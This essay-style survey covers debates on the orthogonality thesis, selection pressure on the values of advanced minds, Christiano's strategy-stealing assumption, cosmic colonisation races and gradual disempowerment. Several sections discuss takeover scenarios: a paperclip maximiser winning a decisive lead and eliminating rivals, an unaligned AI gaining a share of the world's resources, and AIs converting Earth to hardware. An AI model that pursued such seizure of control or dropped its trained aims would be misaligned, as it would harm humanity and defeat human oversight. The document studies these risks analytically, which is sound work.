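Land's main target is the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final aim. The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, a machine that may understand human morality better than any human does but whose only final aim is to make paperclips. The thesis resembles David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions.

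The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form. According to the weak form, for any aim that an agent could feasibly pursue, there is some possible agent of arbitrarily high intelligence that pursues it. The strong form adds that building such an agent involves no special difficulty beyond the difficulty of the aim itself. Taylor restates this in terms of the length of computer programs. If C is the length of the shortest program that does a job, then roughly

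C(intelligence with aim) ≈ C(intelligence) + C(aim) + a constant.

In his main argument, Yudkowsky imagines aliens credibly offering a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. Humans would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many of them. Mining and metallurgy work the same way whatever the miner's motive, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same knowledge.

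This makes the weak form hard to deny, but the strong form is less certain. One defender of the thesis gives an example that is awkward for it: a machine that aims to fill the universe with paperclips and believes that 4 is a prime number. The aim is simple to state, but a mind with that belief might keep having trouble with arithmetic. He does not know whether the effort needed to build such a machine would be in proportion to the simplicity of its aim.

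Neither form of the orthogonality thesis predicts which minds will actually arise. Even if minds with many different aims are possible, competition could make nearly all existing minds want the same thing. The thesis therefore counters the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, but it does not show that agents with different aims could all survive selection.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

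Under Taylor's obliqueness thesis, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. She rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and the idea that all minds converge on one aim.

Against convergence, she points to free parameters in the standard theory of ideal rationality, meaning quantities that the theory leaves undetermined. An ideal agent assigns a probability P(*w*) to each way the world *w* might be, and a utility U(*a*, *w*) to the result of taking action *a* in that world. It then chooses the action that maximises

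Σ P(*w*) U(*a*, *w*), summed over all *w*.

A fixed rule determines how evidence changes an agent's probabilities, but not which probabilities the agent starts with. On questions that no evidence can settle, different agents' probabilities never have to converge. The theory also requires preferences to be consistent but places no other constraint on the utility function U. Two ideal reasoners could therefore agree about every testable fact and still want different things, such as forests or cathedrals.

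The strong orthogonality thesis fails even with these free parameters, because agents with limited intelligence are often inconsistent. Suppose that a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If he starts with cocoa, he will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for cocoa. He ends up with the drink he started with and three pence less. Economists call this a money pump. A more intelligent man is more likely to notice the problem and change one of his preferences. Thinking has then changed what he wants, but consistency alone does not determine which preference he should give up, so another man in the same position may end up wanting something different.

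Taylor also argues that we cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour. Imagine a woman who thinks that the chance of rain is 20 per cent. Getting wet would reduce her comfort by 10 units, and carrying an umbrella would reduce it by 1, whatever the weather. Her expected loss is 2 without the umbrella and 1 with it, so she takes it. A second woman thinks that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, but getting wet would reduce her comfort by only 4 units, and carrying the umbrella would reduce it by 0.4 in rain and 1.6 in dry weather. Her expected losses are also 2 and 1, so she takes it too. In general, an agent's choices stay the same if we multiply the probability of any possible world by some factor and divide the utilities in that world by the same factor.

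If the same choices fit several pairs of beliefs and values, and learning changes beliefs, it is harder to identify a separate set of values that learning does not change. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency. She is right, because a mind could store its beliefs and values separately even if its behaviour did not reveal this.

Her model of a mind without such a division is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It runs a market in which more and more computer programs bet on the statements, and proofs settle many of the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the chosen axioms, so their probabilities can converge to different values in different versions of the market. These probabilities still change over time as the market makes them consistent with one another, and nobody can list in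 advance all the statements that will behave this way. Taylor thinks the values of advanced agents may similarly change over time without necessarily becoming the same. The algorithm is only an analogy, though, because it bets on mathematics and a mind wants things.

Taylor's argument from changing concepts is closer to ordinary life. Suppose a noble family wants its land to pass only to people of its own blood. Its members then learn from genetics that blood does not carry ancestry, and that after enough generations a person may have inherited no DNA from a particular ancestor. The family must then decide whether "our blood" means descent or shared DNA, and who inherits the land may depend on the choice. Formally, if *y* describes the world in the new concepts, the family can keep its old utility function U by using U(φ(*y*)), where φ translates new descriptions into old ones. But neither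 genetics nor the old aim determines which translation to use. Taylor knows of attempts to find a general method and thinks none is satisfactory, though she says she would change her mind if someone found a satisfactory one.

Many values survive such changes easily. People still wanted to drink water after learning that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Values that depend on a mistaken or vague idea are more vulnerable, and these may include important ones, such as the value people place on free will or on remaining the same person. Taylor also observes that people who think a lot about ethics often adopt views that others find strange, as the philosopher Peter Singer has done. That is weaker evidence, because people who enjoy revising their values may be especially likely to take up philosophy.

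She compares influencing the future to steering a boat in a current. Someone who ignores the current will miss the destination, but drifting gives up whatever choice the rudder allows. The founders of Mechanize also described a stream, but in theirs nobody is steering.

How much one can steer depends on the strength of the current. Taylor's rough guess is that the relation between intelligence and values is three degrees away from full convergence, though she admits it is unclear what this number measures. In the boat analogy, three degrees would mean that the boat moves through the water at about a twentieth of the speed of the current. Over 100 kilometres, it could reach points up to about 5 kilometres to either side of where it would have drifted. That is a small distance compared with the journey, but it could decide whether the boat reaches a harbour. As another reader told Taylor, if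 advanced minds can still end up with different values, it matters as much as ever which values they have.

Taylor suggests that little of humanity may remain in the far future, and that its influence may persist as the QWERTY keyboard has, through an early choice that later technology never removed. A civilisation of minds far more capable than humans might still use parts of human language, or the rules by which present-day computers exchange data, because it grew out of a world that used them. She finds this more likely than a superintelligence that shares human values. Such conventions would show that the civilisation descended from a human one, but they would preserve very little of what humans cared about. January, for example, is still named after the Roman god Janus, though hardly anyone who uses the name worships him.

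### The 2026 restatement and its critics

In 2026 the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* defended a version of Land's view that depends more directly on competition. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. But it denies that we should expect a mind that can examine and improve itself to keep a narrow aim it happened to acquire in training. It argues that among agents competing in rich environments, those whose aims naturally involve gaining intelligence, learning about the world and keeping their options open have a systematic advantage.

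The essay's most specific argument is that a narrow aim gives a machine extra work, which the essay calls an alignment tax. To remain devoted to paperclips, a machine has to keep its idea of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changes, go on caring about paperclips after learning that the aim was an accident, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It has to do this while competing with rivals that pursue general ability directly.

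Such a handicap may exist, but the essay does not estimate its size. Suppose that preserving the definition of a paperclip reduces a machine's growth rate by one part in a million. If its rival grows by 3 per cent a year, the machine would take about 23 million years to fall to half the rival's size, and growth at that rate would reach physical limits long before then. The machine could also put off most decisions about what counts as a paperclip until it had finished competing. The essay replies that selection tests whether an agent's motives remain stable as it reflects and meets unexpected problems, not only whether it can pursue useful means for a while. If so, the handicap could be much larger, but showing this would require evidence about how such minds behave.

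The essay uses humans as evidence. Evolution gave them desires for food, sex, status and exploration, and with enough intelligence some of these grew into much more abstract interests. A drive to explore the next valley became a wish to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. These cases support Taylor's claim that intelligence changes values. They give less support to Land, because the new aims vary widely. The essay's examples include monasteries, chess, concern for animals and loyalty to dead strangers. A monk who gives up sex and wealth to pray has moved far from what selection favoured in his ancestors, but not towards maximising intelligence.

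A system with a narrow aim might also need to win only once. A paperclip maximiser that gained a decisive lead could eliminate its competitors and lock in its aim. The essay treats this as a serious objection, but replies that keeping permanent control would still require enormous intelligence, because the maximiser would have to repair itself, supervise its descendants and anticipate new threats. But the maximiser can need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, just as a farmer may spend his life studying the weather because he wants a harvest.

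Some critics objected that the essay disputes a claim that is not part of the orthogonality thesis. The thesis concerns which minds a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and these critics consider it obvious that competition favours some aims over others. Defenders of the essay replied that people often use the thesis to dismiss the idea that an AI might adopt complex or interesting aims. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final aims. A poll of 16 volunteers cannot show how common this misunderstanding is, but some people evidently read the thesis as a forecast rather than a claim about possible minds.

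Other critics doubt that competition reliably favours intelligence. One reader commented on the essay that ants are very successful with little intelligence, and suggested that small agents able to copy themselves with few resources and steal useful mechanisms might defeat very clever ones through speed, numbers and variety. The reply was that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than they could adapt. This is a fair reply about ants, but it doesn't refute the underlying point that thinking uses energy.

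Suppose a mind of size *i* gathers 12√*i* units of energy and uses 2*i* units for thinking. Its surplus is 12√*i* − 2*i*, which is greatest at *i* = 9, where 18 units remain for growth or reproduction. A mind four times as large gathers twice as much energy, 72 units, but spends all of it on thinking. Selection on surplus would then favour the smaller mind.

More intelligent agents can escape this limit by finding new sources of energy, as humans did with coal and uranium. Taylor adds that strategy and numbers both help in conflict, so she expects winning groups to combine simple agents with very intelligent ones. But if physics leaves no new sources to find, whatever exploits the remaining ones most efficiently may have the advantage. Critics describe one such possibility, a swarm of "locusts", or simple probes that copy themselves and consume everything they reach. This swarm would preserve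 neither present values nor the growth of intelligence that Land admires.

The essay lists several findings that would count against it, such as increasingly capable AI models keeping the literal targets of their training through major changes in their concepts, or agents with rigid aims regularly defeating agents that seek intelligence. The second finding bears most directly on how many paths are admissible. If agents with many different aims compete equally well when they use the same means, selection could leave the choice among values open even if Taylor is right that thinking changes values.

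### The thermodynamic claim

Effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological growth, offered a more physical version of the idea in 2022. Its founders claimed that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this tendency along. Some versions even equate the good with producing entropy, and so with losing usable energy. Taylor objects that living things depend on keeping entropy low locally, even though they increase it in their surroundings.

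The second law of thermodynamics, which states that the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, rules out no path that is physically possible. Hospitals and prisons both satisfy it. A version that favours faster entropy production would rank civilisations strangely, although it might appear to rule out more paths. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while humanity uses roughly 20. Nearly all of that absorbed energy would leave the planet as heat whether or not anyone lived here, and a lifeless planet with darker rocks could produce more entropy than a living one.

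To prefer the living planet, accelerationists have to count only the energy that agents capture and use. Their claim then resembles Lotka and Odum's principle of maximum power, under which quite different machines can perform almost equally well. This measure also doesn't distinguish between people using the energy to heat hospitals and using it to make paperclips.

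## Whether different aims can compete equally well

After a contest, winners can spend the same resources in different ways, like the two sisters who earned equal salaries and spent them, one on horses and the other on a hospital. Some writers think the same could be true of whole civilisations. In their view, selection determines how agents behave while they compete, but not what they ultimately want.

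A little algebra makes the argument precise. Let *s*(*c*) be the share of all resources that an agent ends up with if it behaves in way *c* during the contest, and let *u* be the value it places on each unit that it can use afterwards. The agent chooses *c* to maximise

*u* × *s*(*c*).

Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change which *c* gives the highest result, so agents that want happy lives, paperclips or cathedrals should all behave alike. Selection acts on behaviour, so it would not favour any of them over the others. The argument can fail if an agent also cares about *c* itself, if the same behaviour earns some agents a smaller share than others, or if a rival doesn't want to use the resources afterwards.

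### Spending the winnings later

Jessica Taylor gives an extreme example of such agreement, comparing a paperclip maximiser with a friendly AI, one that aims at what is good for humanity. Both would turn most of the Earth into computing hardware, replace living things with simulations or microscopic machines, collect the Sun's energy faster, and soon send self-copying probes across the galaxy. They would disagree about whether the probes should finally build something like a human utopia or enormous paperclip structures, but Taylor thinks this disagreement would probably matter only after millions of years.

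The example also shows how much of value can be destroyed on the way to a good end. In both futures the AI destroys the living forests, which is a loss to anyone who values them. An AI that valued the forests for their own sake would leave them standing, so it would no longer act like its rival. The two AIs behave alike only if the friendly one cares almost entirely about what exists at the end.

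In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, estimated how much having aims besides expansion would handicap a civilisation in a race to settle other galaxies. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could also spread at nearly full speed if they waited to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could.

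The Eudaimonians' probes have to carry an instruction that Locust probes don't need, to build something worthwhile at the end. A probe already needs software, star maps and technical knowledge that might fill exabytes (billions of gigabytes), so Shulman guesses that the instruction might add a billionth to its stored data. Its machinery may weigh far more than its data, so the journey might slow by only a trillionth. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind and arrive less than four days late. Accidents along the way, such as meteorite impacts, would matter more.

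Whether a handicap is fatal depends on how far the race goes. Suppose that two civilisations start a distance *D* apart, that their probes fly in straight lines, and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If the slower side travels at a fraction *k* of the faster side's speed, the places that it reaches first form a ball of radius

*kD*/(1 − *k*²),

and everything outside the ball goes to the faster side. For civilisations 10 light years apart and a handicap of a trillionth, the radius is about 5 trillion light years. In an endless universe that would still be a tiny enclave. But Shulman points out that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, leaving only those within some billions of light years. The race would end long before the faster probes could surround the slower ones.

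Fuel is a bigger problem than stored instructions. Colonisers in a hurry might dismantle whole solar systems to gain a little speed, which the economist Robin Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons. Shulman replied that the Eudaimonians would do the same early on, whenever reaching more galaxies left them with more resources in the end. They would stop near the end of the race, because burning the last galaxies would gain them nothing. Hanson agreed that patient colonisers could manage this, but thought it would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

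Settlers who save resources for later also have to defend them. One reader objected that defence might take all their resources. Shulman thought that the distances between stars would help the settlers, but that defence might interfere with very long plans, such as waiting trillions of years for a colder universe in which the same energy does more computing. Settlers in danger could instead use their resources quickly, though they would get less from them.

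### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) makes the same idea an explicit premise about AI. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose aims people do not share) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gives them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it.

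The name comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Christiano's version concerns the future, which lacks the fixed rules of a board game, and it is a conjecture rather than a theorem.

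Christiano needed this premise for an argument that Taylor had made. Suppose that an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and that 99 groups of humans control 1 per cent each. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with about 1 per cent, leaving humans with about 99 per cent in total. If the AI can do something that the groups cannot copy, the symmetry no longer holds and the AI's share may grow.

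His own list of possible failures includes the difficulty of building AI that serves human aims, the fragility of human beings, and rivals that are more persuasive or more reckless. He also worries that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. He treats the assumption partly as a research goal, something people might be able to make true.

The programmer Wei Dai, who questioned the essay at length, noted that flexible influence is useful only if people can still get most of what they want by using it later. For example, a man who postpones seeing his dying father until he is rich may have copied a good strategy for making money, but he loses the time with his father that he wanted the money for.

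Dai and Christiano also disagreed about impatience. Christiano expected people who care less about the distant future to end up with a smaller share of it, but he thought the loss would happen only once, as when Gandhi delays taking a pill but then grows as fast as his rival. Dai replied that even a single loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value.

Dai's deeper worry was that if the AI doing the copying respects its owner's wishes, it may also defer to his mistakes. An owner who cannot understand a subtle strategy may not let his AI use it. Christiano said he meant broad instructions, such as to make money and keep it under the owner's control, rather than narrow ones, such as to start a car company. Dai suspected that Christiano assumed narrow wishes when arguing that such an AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano accepted that his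 terms were confusing but doubted that they hid an important problem. The disagreement matters because the symmetry argument needs an AI that is both obedient and as good a strategist as its rivals, and so far it only assumes that people can build one.

### Labour, values and what people value

In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the labour in an economy from the values that direct it and from what those values favour. When parents hire a guard to protect their children at night, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what those values favour. The three often coincide today, as when a woman bakes bread to feed herself.

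Like the founders of Mechanize, Carlsmith expects machines to outcompete human labour eventually. He points out that the lasting demand some people expect for human priests and poets depends on humans still having money to pay them. If a good future requires humans to keep doing much of the work, it also requires severe limits on competition.

Human values could still compete if machines worked on people's behalf. An AI assistant might earn money, fight wars and negotiate for a person, then bring back resources for that person to enjoy. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts that a person's values can be separated so neatly from the rest of the mind. Taylor's objections to separating beliefs from values give this doubt some support. But people already delegate in this way on a small scale. Someone who knows nothing about shares can pay a fund manager to invest their savings, then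 spend the profits on their garden.

Making AI serve human values can be a competitive disadvantage in two ways. Getting an AI to pursue somebody's aims may take extra work, which AI alignment researchers try to reduce. The aims themselves may also be a handicap, even for an AI that pursues them perfectly. Carlsmith concentrates on this second disadvantage and lists several ways good values might lose to others.

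### Agents that want only to expand

Carlsmith's main example is an agent like Shulman's Locusts, which wants to grow and consume resources for no further purpose. A friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser both lose if they burn galaxies in a race, so they have a reason to agree to slow down. Carlsmith argues that no such bargain is possible with locusts, because they don't regard burning a galaxy as a loss. If they also enjoy building weapons, nobody can persuade them to avoid an arms race either.

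Postponing consumption removes only part of this disadvantage. A patient civilisation can burn resources as long as doing so leaves it with more in the end, but locusts will burn more than that. Suppose that burning half of every galaxy lets a civilisation reach 100 galaxies, and that burning all of them lets it reach 101. The patient civilisation burns half, because half of 100 galaxies is worth more to it than 101 burnt ones, so the locusts, which burn everything, spread slightly faster.

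How much the patient side loses depends on how much speed the extra fuel adds. Carlsmith imagines locusts burning a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. If civilisations are 10 light years apart, the formula for the slower side's territory gives a radius of only about 500 light years, far smaller than our galaxy. A 1 per cent handicap would therefore be disastrous for the slower of two close neighbours, while Shulman's handicap of a trillionth would hardly matter.

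The speed of light limits such gains. A probe already travelling at 99 per cent of that speed can't go much more than 1 per cent faster however much fuel it burns, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes about three and a half times as much energy as reaching 99. These last gains in speed are small, but they could still decide the race for near neighbours. This part of the argument depends on engineering that nobody has done, and Carlsmith says he is no expert on it.

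It also matters whether locusts would ever exist. Carlsmith admits that he can choose whichever rival does the most damage, and that real competition may never produce this one. He still worries that selection could gradually push agents in that direction by favouring those that start to value growth and power for their own sake. His remedy is to stop anyone from creating such agents, or to keep them from growing powerful, but this would take a degree of control over everyone else that he finds frightening in itself.

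A commenter on the talk thought that Carlsmith was exaggerating the danger, and estimated that simply letting locusts compete would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. This is a personal estimate and comes from a single judgement, that the chance of space warfare mostly favouring the defender is perhaps 80 per cent. Attackers would have to send weapons over enormous distances, so whoever reached a star first could hold it by spending a small part of its resources on defence. The figure follows if locusts take nothing of importance when defence is easy and everything when it is not:

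0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

Small changes to these assumptions matter. If locusts also won a tenth of the available value in the safer case by arriving first, the loss would be 28 per cent. The commenter also mentioned a major counterargument, that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, which would force defenders to build less efficient ones.

The same commenter listed vacuum decay as a separate danger. In this hypothetical process, empty space collapses into a lower-energy state, and the collapse spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its way. If it can be triggered, an agent with very few resources could ruin everyone else's plans. Saving resources for later would not protect against this, because the collapse would destroy them too. Another reader thought it contradictory to fear vacuum decay while believing that defence has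 the advantage. The commenter replied that the estimate about defence concerned attackers who want to take resources, and vacuum decay leaves none to take.

### Moral constraints and harmful strategies

Some people refuse to lie, steal or kill even when it would help them win. Carlsmith lists such constraints as another possible disadvantage, since a paperclip maximiser has no reason to share them. Postponement doesn't remove this disadvantage. A builder who refuses to bribe planning officers can delay buying a yacht until he has won the contracts, but he has to act honestly while competing for them. In the algebra, he cares about the behaviour *c* as well as the share it brings.

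How much a builder loses by refusing to pay bribes depends on the rival. If the rival also refuses, neither loses anything. A reputation for honesty may even win some customers. But honesty is probably not always the more profitable policy, and the constraint changes a builder's behaviour only when dishonesty would be more profitable.

The winning strategy may also do so much harm that a decent agent would rather not use it. If *h*(*c*) is the harm that an agent sees in behaviour *c*, the agent now maximises *u* × *s*(*c*) − *h*(*c*). Suppose that *u* is 100, that a strategy based on forced labour wins 50 per cent of all resources, and that a gentler one wins 40 per cent. If the agent counts the harm of forced labour as 20 and that of the gentler strategy as zero, the first is worth 50 − 20 = 30 and the second 40. The agent therefore chooses the gentler strategy and ends up with fewer resources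 than a rival that doesn't mind using forced labour.

Postponement can't undo harm that has already happened, and a longer contest may add to it. A reader raised a version of this problem with Shulman, asking whether the probes themselves might suffer, for instance if running out of energy felt like starvation. He replied that probes consist largely of engines, fuel, shielding and factories, with little room for thinking, so the happy lives created later would far outweigh any suffering on the way. That answer will satisfy someone who adds up good and bad over the whole of history, but not someone who thinks it wrong to make one being suffer for the benefit of others.

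Carlsmith thinks that about a hundred years of success for liberal democracies is a small sample from which to judge all possible political systems. That success may lead people who live in these countries to expect gentle strategies to win anyway, but less attractive systems may turn out to be stronger in conditions that have not yet arisen.

### People who need protection

Anyone who cares about biological humans is at a disadvantage because they have to keep those humans alive during the contest. A paperclip maximiser can put off making paperclips until the contest is over, but keeping people alive can't be postponed, because they already exist and need air, food and moderate temperatures every day.

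An economy that eventually collected most of the Sun's energy would need very little of it to feed people. If each of 8 billion people used 10 kilowatts, a generous allowance for all their energy, the total would be 80 terawatts, or about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. Feeding people would be a larger burden early on, while machines and people still shared one planet and the machines could use the same land and power.

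The risk of attack may matter more than the cost of food. An enemy can easily hurt people, for instance by poisoning the air, and can demand concessions for not doing so. Parents are easier to blackmail than people with no children, however well they manage their money. Carlsmith calls this a unique vulnerability of good values, although a rival that valued some other fragile thing would share it. Spreading people among many well-defended places, or keeping copies of their minds if that is possible, would reduce the danger. Both remedies change how people live, so they may reduce the continuity they were meant to protect.

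### Keeping the same aims

Postponing spending works only if the agent still wants the same things later. The debate over whether competition will stop shaping values is largely about whether this condition holds. People who value hard work may get richer than people who value pleasure, which suggests that selection will favour the first group. The usual reply is that far-sighted lovers of pleasure can work equally hard now and enjoy themselves later. But they need to make sure that their future selves, and any machines that succeed them, will still want the pleasure. Agents who don't mind what their successors want, provided the successors are powerful, don't need this safeguard.

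Caution of this kind has drawbacks in ordinary life. Some religious believers avoid books that might weaken their faith, and miss whatever else the books contain. A country that founds no colonies for fear of rebellion may have less influence than one that took the risk. If the same holds for advanced minds, selection would favour agents that keep their values fairly stable without insisting on perfect copies. One defender of this view also gives a personal estimate, at least a 30 per cent chance that competition will continue to shape values indefinitely.

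A critic replied that an advanced civilisation able to take stars apart could check its successors thoroughly using a negligible share of its energy, and would have good reason to, since a mistake could create a dangerous enemy. He also expected that minds would need only a handful of redesigns to become good enough at this checking to keep their values fixed. The number of redesigns matters a great deal. If each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing an agent's final aims, the aims have about a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10 redesigns and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

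The defender answered that checking might never become routine, because each new kind of mind could need a new method. A neural network that wants paperclips may understand the source of its desire no better than humans understand the source of theirs. He also conjectured that the pressure to be careless is greatest near a new frontier of territory or ideas. Whoever moves first benefits from the new resources, and unfamiliar conditions make successors harder to check.

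Shulman argued that computers can resist mutation far better than animals can, because they can compare several copies of the same data. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point, at least two will be wrong there only about 3 times in a million. This protects the text of an instruction very well, but it helps less when a new mind has to work out what an old instruction to create happy lives means, because every copy has the same ambiguous wording.

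Waiting makes this problem worse because it leaves more time for aims to change. An agent that doubts whether it can keep its aims has a reason to spend some of its resources early, even if doing so makes it less competitive. Stopping to think can also put an agent behind its competitors. The commenter who made the estimate about locusts warned that a race to launch probes could favour people who don't pause to reflect, and that safeguards sent later might never catch up with the first probes.

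### Unequal persuasion

Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people who hold view A convert to view B each year, while 1 per cent of those who hold B convert to A. The share holding A then moves towards one third, whatever the starting numbers and even if both groups are equally rich and equally careful with money. If nobody converted from B to A, it would move towards zero. Saving does not prevent this, because converts will spend their savings on something else.

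One proposal is to separate deliberation from competition. AI systems would compete for resources on people's behalf while people, with some protection from manipulation, decided how they wanted to use those resources. This seems easier than persuading everyone to stop competing until they have finished thinking. But people also learn what they want by talking to those who disagree with them, and a sincere argument may be hard to tell from a manipulative one. A group that shut out all persuasive outsiders would keep its mistaken values along with the rest.

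## Whether competition wears values away or produces them

Putting values aside until a competition ends protects only the values that can be postponed. A town can delay building a cathedral for a century, but people living through that century can't delay having friends until it ends. Some writers expect long competition to eliminate everything people value that doesn't help someone win. Others reply that competition produced kindness, friendship and a sense of fairness, so it could produce them again.

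### Futures that nobody would choose

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines two futures in which technology keeps improving while nearly everything worth having disappears. He calls one the Mindless Outsourcers. People copy their minds on to computers, and engineers learn to split minds into modules and connect those of different people. Someone rents an arithmetic module to do his accounts, later hires a language module to put his thoughts into words, and then an executive module to manage his life. People who insist on doing their own thinking slowly lose ground to those who buy it in. Eventually nobody may be conscious, even though economic activity continues.

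In the other future, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive labour, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. People enjoy jokes, dancing and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors, but the same tastes may not help anyone in a different economy.

Bostrom doesn't predict either future. For example, whole minds of a roughly human kind could remain the most efficient if modules work well only with others built to fit them. He argues against assuming that evolution will keep producing good things because it has so far. Suppose life dies out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it begins. Anyone able to look back on the history of life would still live on one of the remaining planets and see a long record of progress. The record alone therefore can't show whether progress is normal or rare.

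Art and play might survive as ways of showing off. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an enormous tail, so peahens can use the tail to judge his health, and humour and music may work in a similar way among people. Bostrom doubts this would save them, because minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would learn more than from a song. Displays like these can also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying their wealth.

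In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi argues that competition has already replaced one way of life that most people would probably have kept. Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

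In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi admits that there are no memoirs by early farmers explaining that they disliked farming but had to do it. His definition also leaves open whether an unchosen result is bad. Farming eventually supported cities, writing and medicine, and many people alive today would prefer it to foraging. But the foragers lost much of what they valued through a process few of them would have accepted, so the change broke continuity of process whether or not the result was good.

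Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies similar reasoning to space. He assumes that settlers want different things, that their colonies act independently, and that an empty star system goes to whoever arrives first. Each colony grows for a while and then launches ships, which he calls seeds, towards other systems. Many of them fail on the way. Let *L* be the distance a seed travels, *T* the time from one landing to the next, and *G* the average number of successful seeds from each colony. At the frontier, selection favours settlers who make

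*L*/*T* as large as possible, subject to *G* ≥ 1.

If colonies at the edge each produced more than one successful seed, some could launch a little sooner or aim a little further, and their descendants would still grow in number while pulling ahead to become the new edge. This continues until colonies at the front only just replace themselves, and anyone who stops there to build something lasting falls behind. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers who fall behind may keep their ancestors' restless habits and hurry after the front.

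Hanson's result depends on his assumptions. He says that slower waves of settlers with quite different preferences might follow, and leaves cooperation and property rights among colonies for later work. Selection needs many generations to have much effect. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops and so pass through many more generations than settlers who make very long journeys.

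Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made the fear that competition wears values away widely known. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who only partly agrees with it, describes how it applies to AI. Machines would copy themselves very fast, competition would leave each of them with barely enough to survive, and they would lose whatever values their makers gave them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a related danger for human institutions. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If machines take over these roles, that reason weakens, even if no machine disobeys.

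### Why the present may be a poor guide

People and countries now do many things that a ruthless competitor would not. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, and many couples have one child or none. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" because economies have grown faster than populations, so people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi compares a subsistence fisherman, who goes hungry if he is wrong about where the fish are, with a person whose opinions about a foreign rebellion hardly affect his survival.

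Yet hard competition can apparently leave room for ritual, at least where the ritual is useful. Assadi also mentions a people in Canada who decided where to hunt caribou by divination with bones. This made the hunters' movements random, so the caribou couldn't learn which places to avoid.

Assadi gives two reasons why competition may become harsher again. First, most tasks presumably have a best method that the laws of nature allow, so growth from better technology must eventually slow, and population may then catch up. Second, rapid change protects habits that selection would otherwise remove. For example, states already have aircraft by the time selection starts to favour the best way of running a state with railways. If technology stopped changing, selection would have enough time to remove these habits.

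Minds on computers could end the dreamtime much sooner. Bostrom suggests that they might double in number within days. A single mind that doubled every week would become more than four million billion minds in a year, and no economy could provide each of them with a comfortable income. The case is weaker for biological humans. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious group that opposed birth control and whose women had nine children on average. But Assadi considers it an open question whether such groups will eventually make up most of the population, and recommends a research note that argues against the idea.

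### How quickly a small cost adds up

Suppose a group keeps a weekly day of rest, and this lowers its yearly growth rate by *d* compared with an otherwise identical rival. Differences in growth compound, so after *t* years the group's size relative to the rival's is exp(−*dt*). If *d* is 0.1 per cent, that is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000, though the group itself may have grown enormously. Bostrom therefore distinguishes between a group that dies out because others take its resources and one that keeps or increases what it has while its share of the whole shrinks towards nothing. He considers both outcomes disastrous, because the winners use up space and matter that could have supported better lives. Someone who mainly wants their own way of life to continue may find a shrinking share much easier to accept than extinction.

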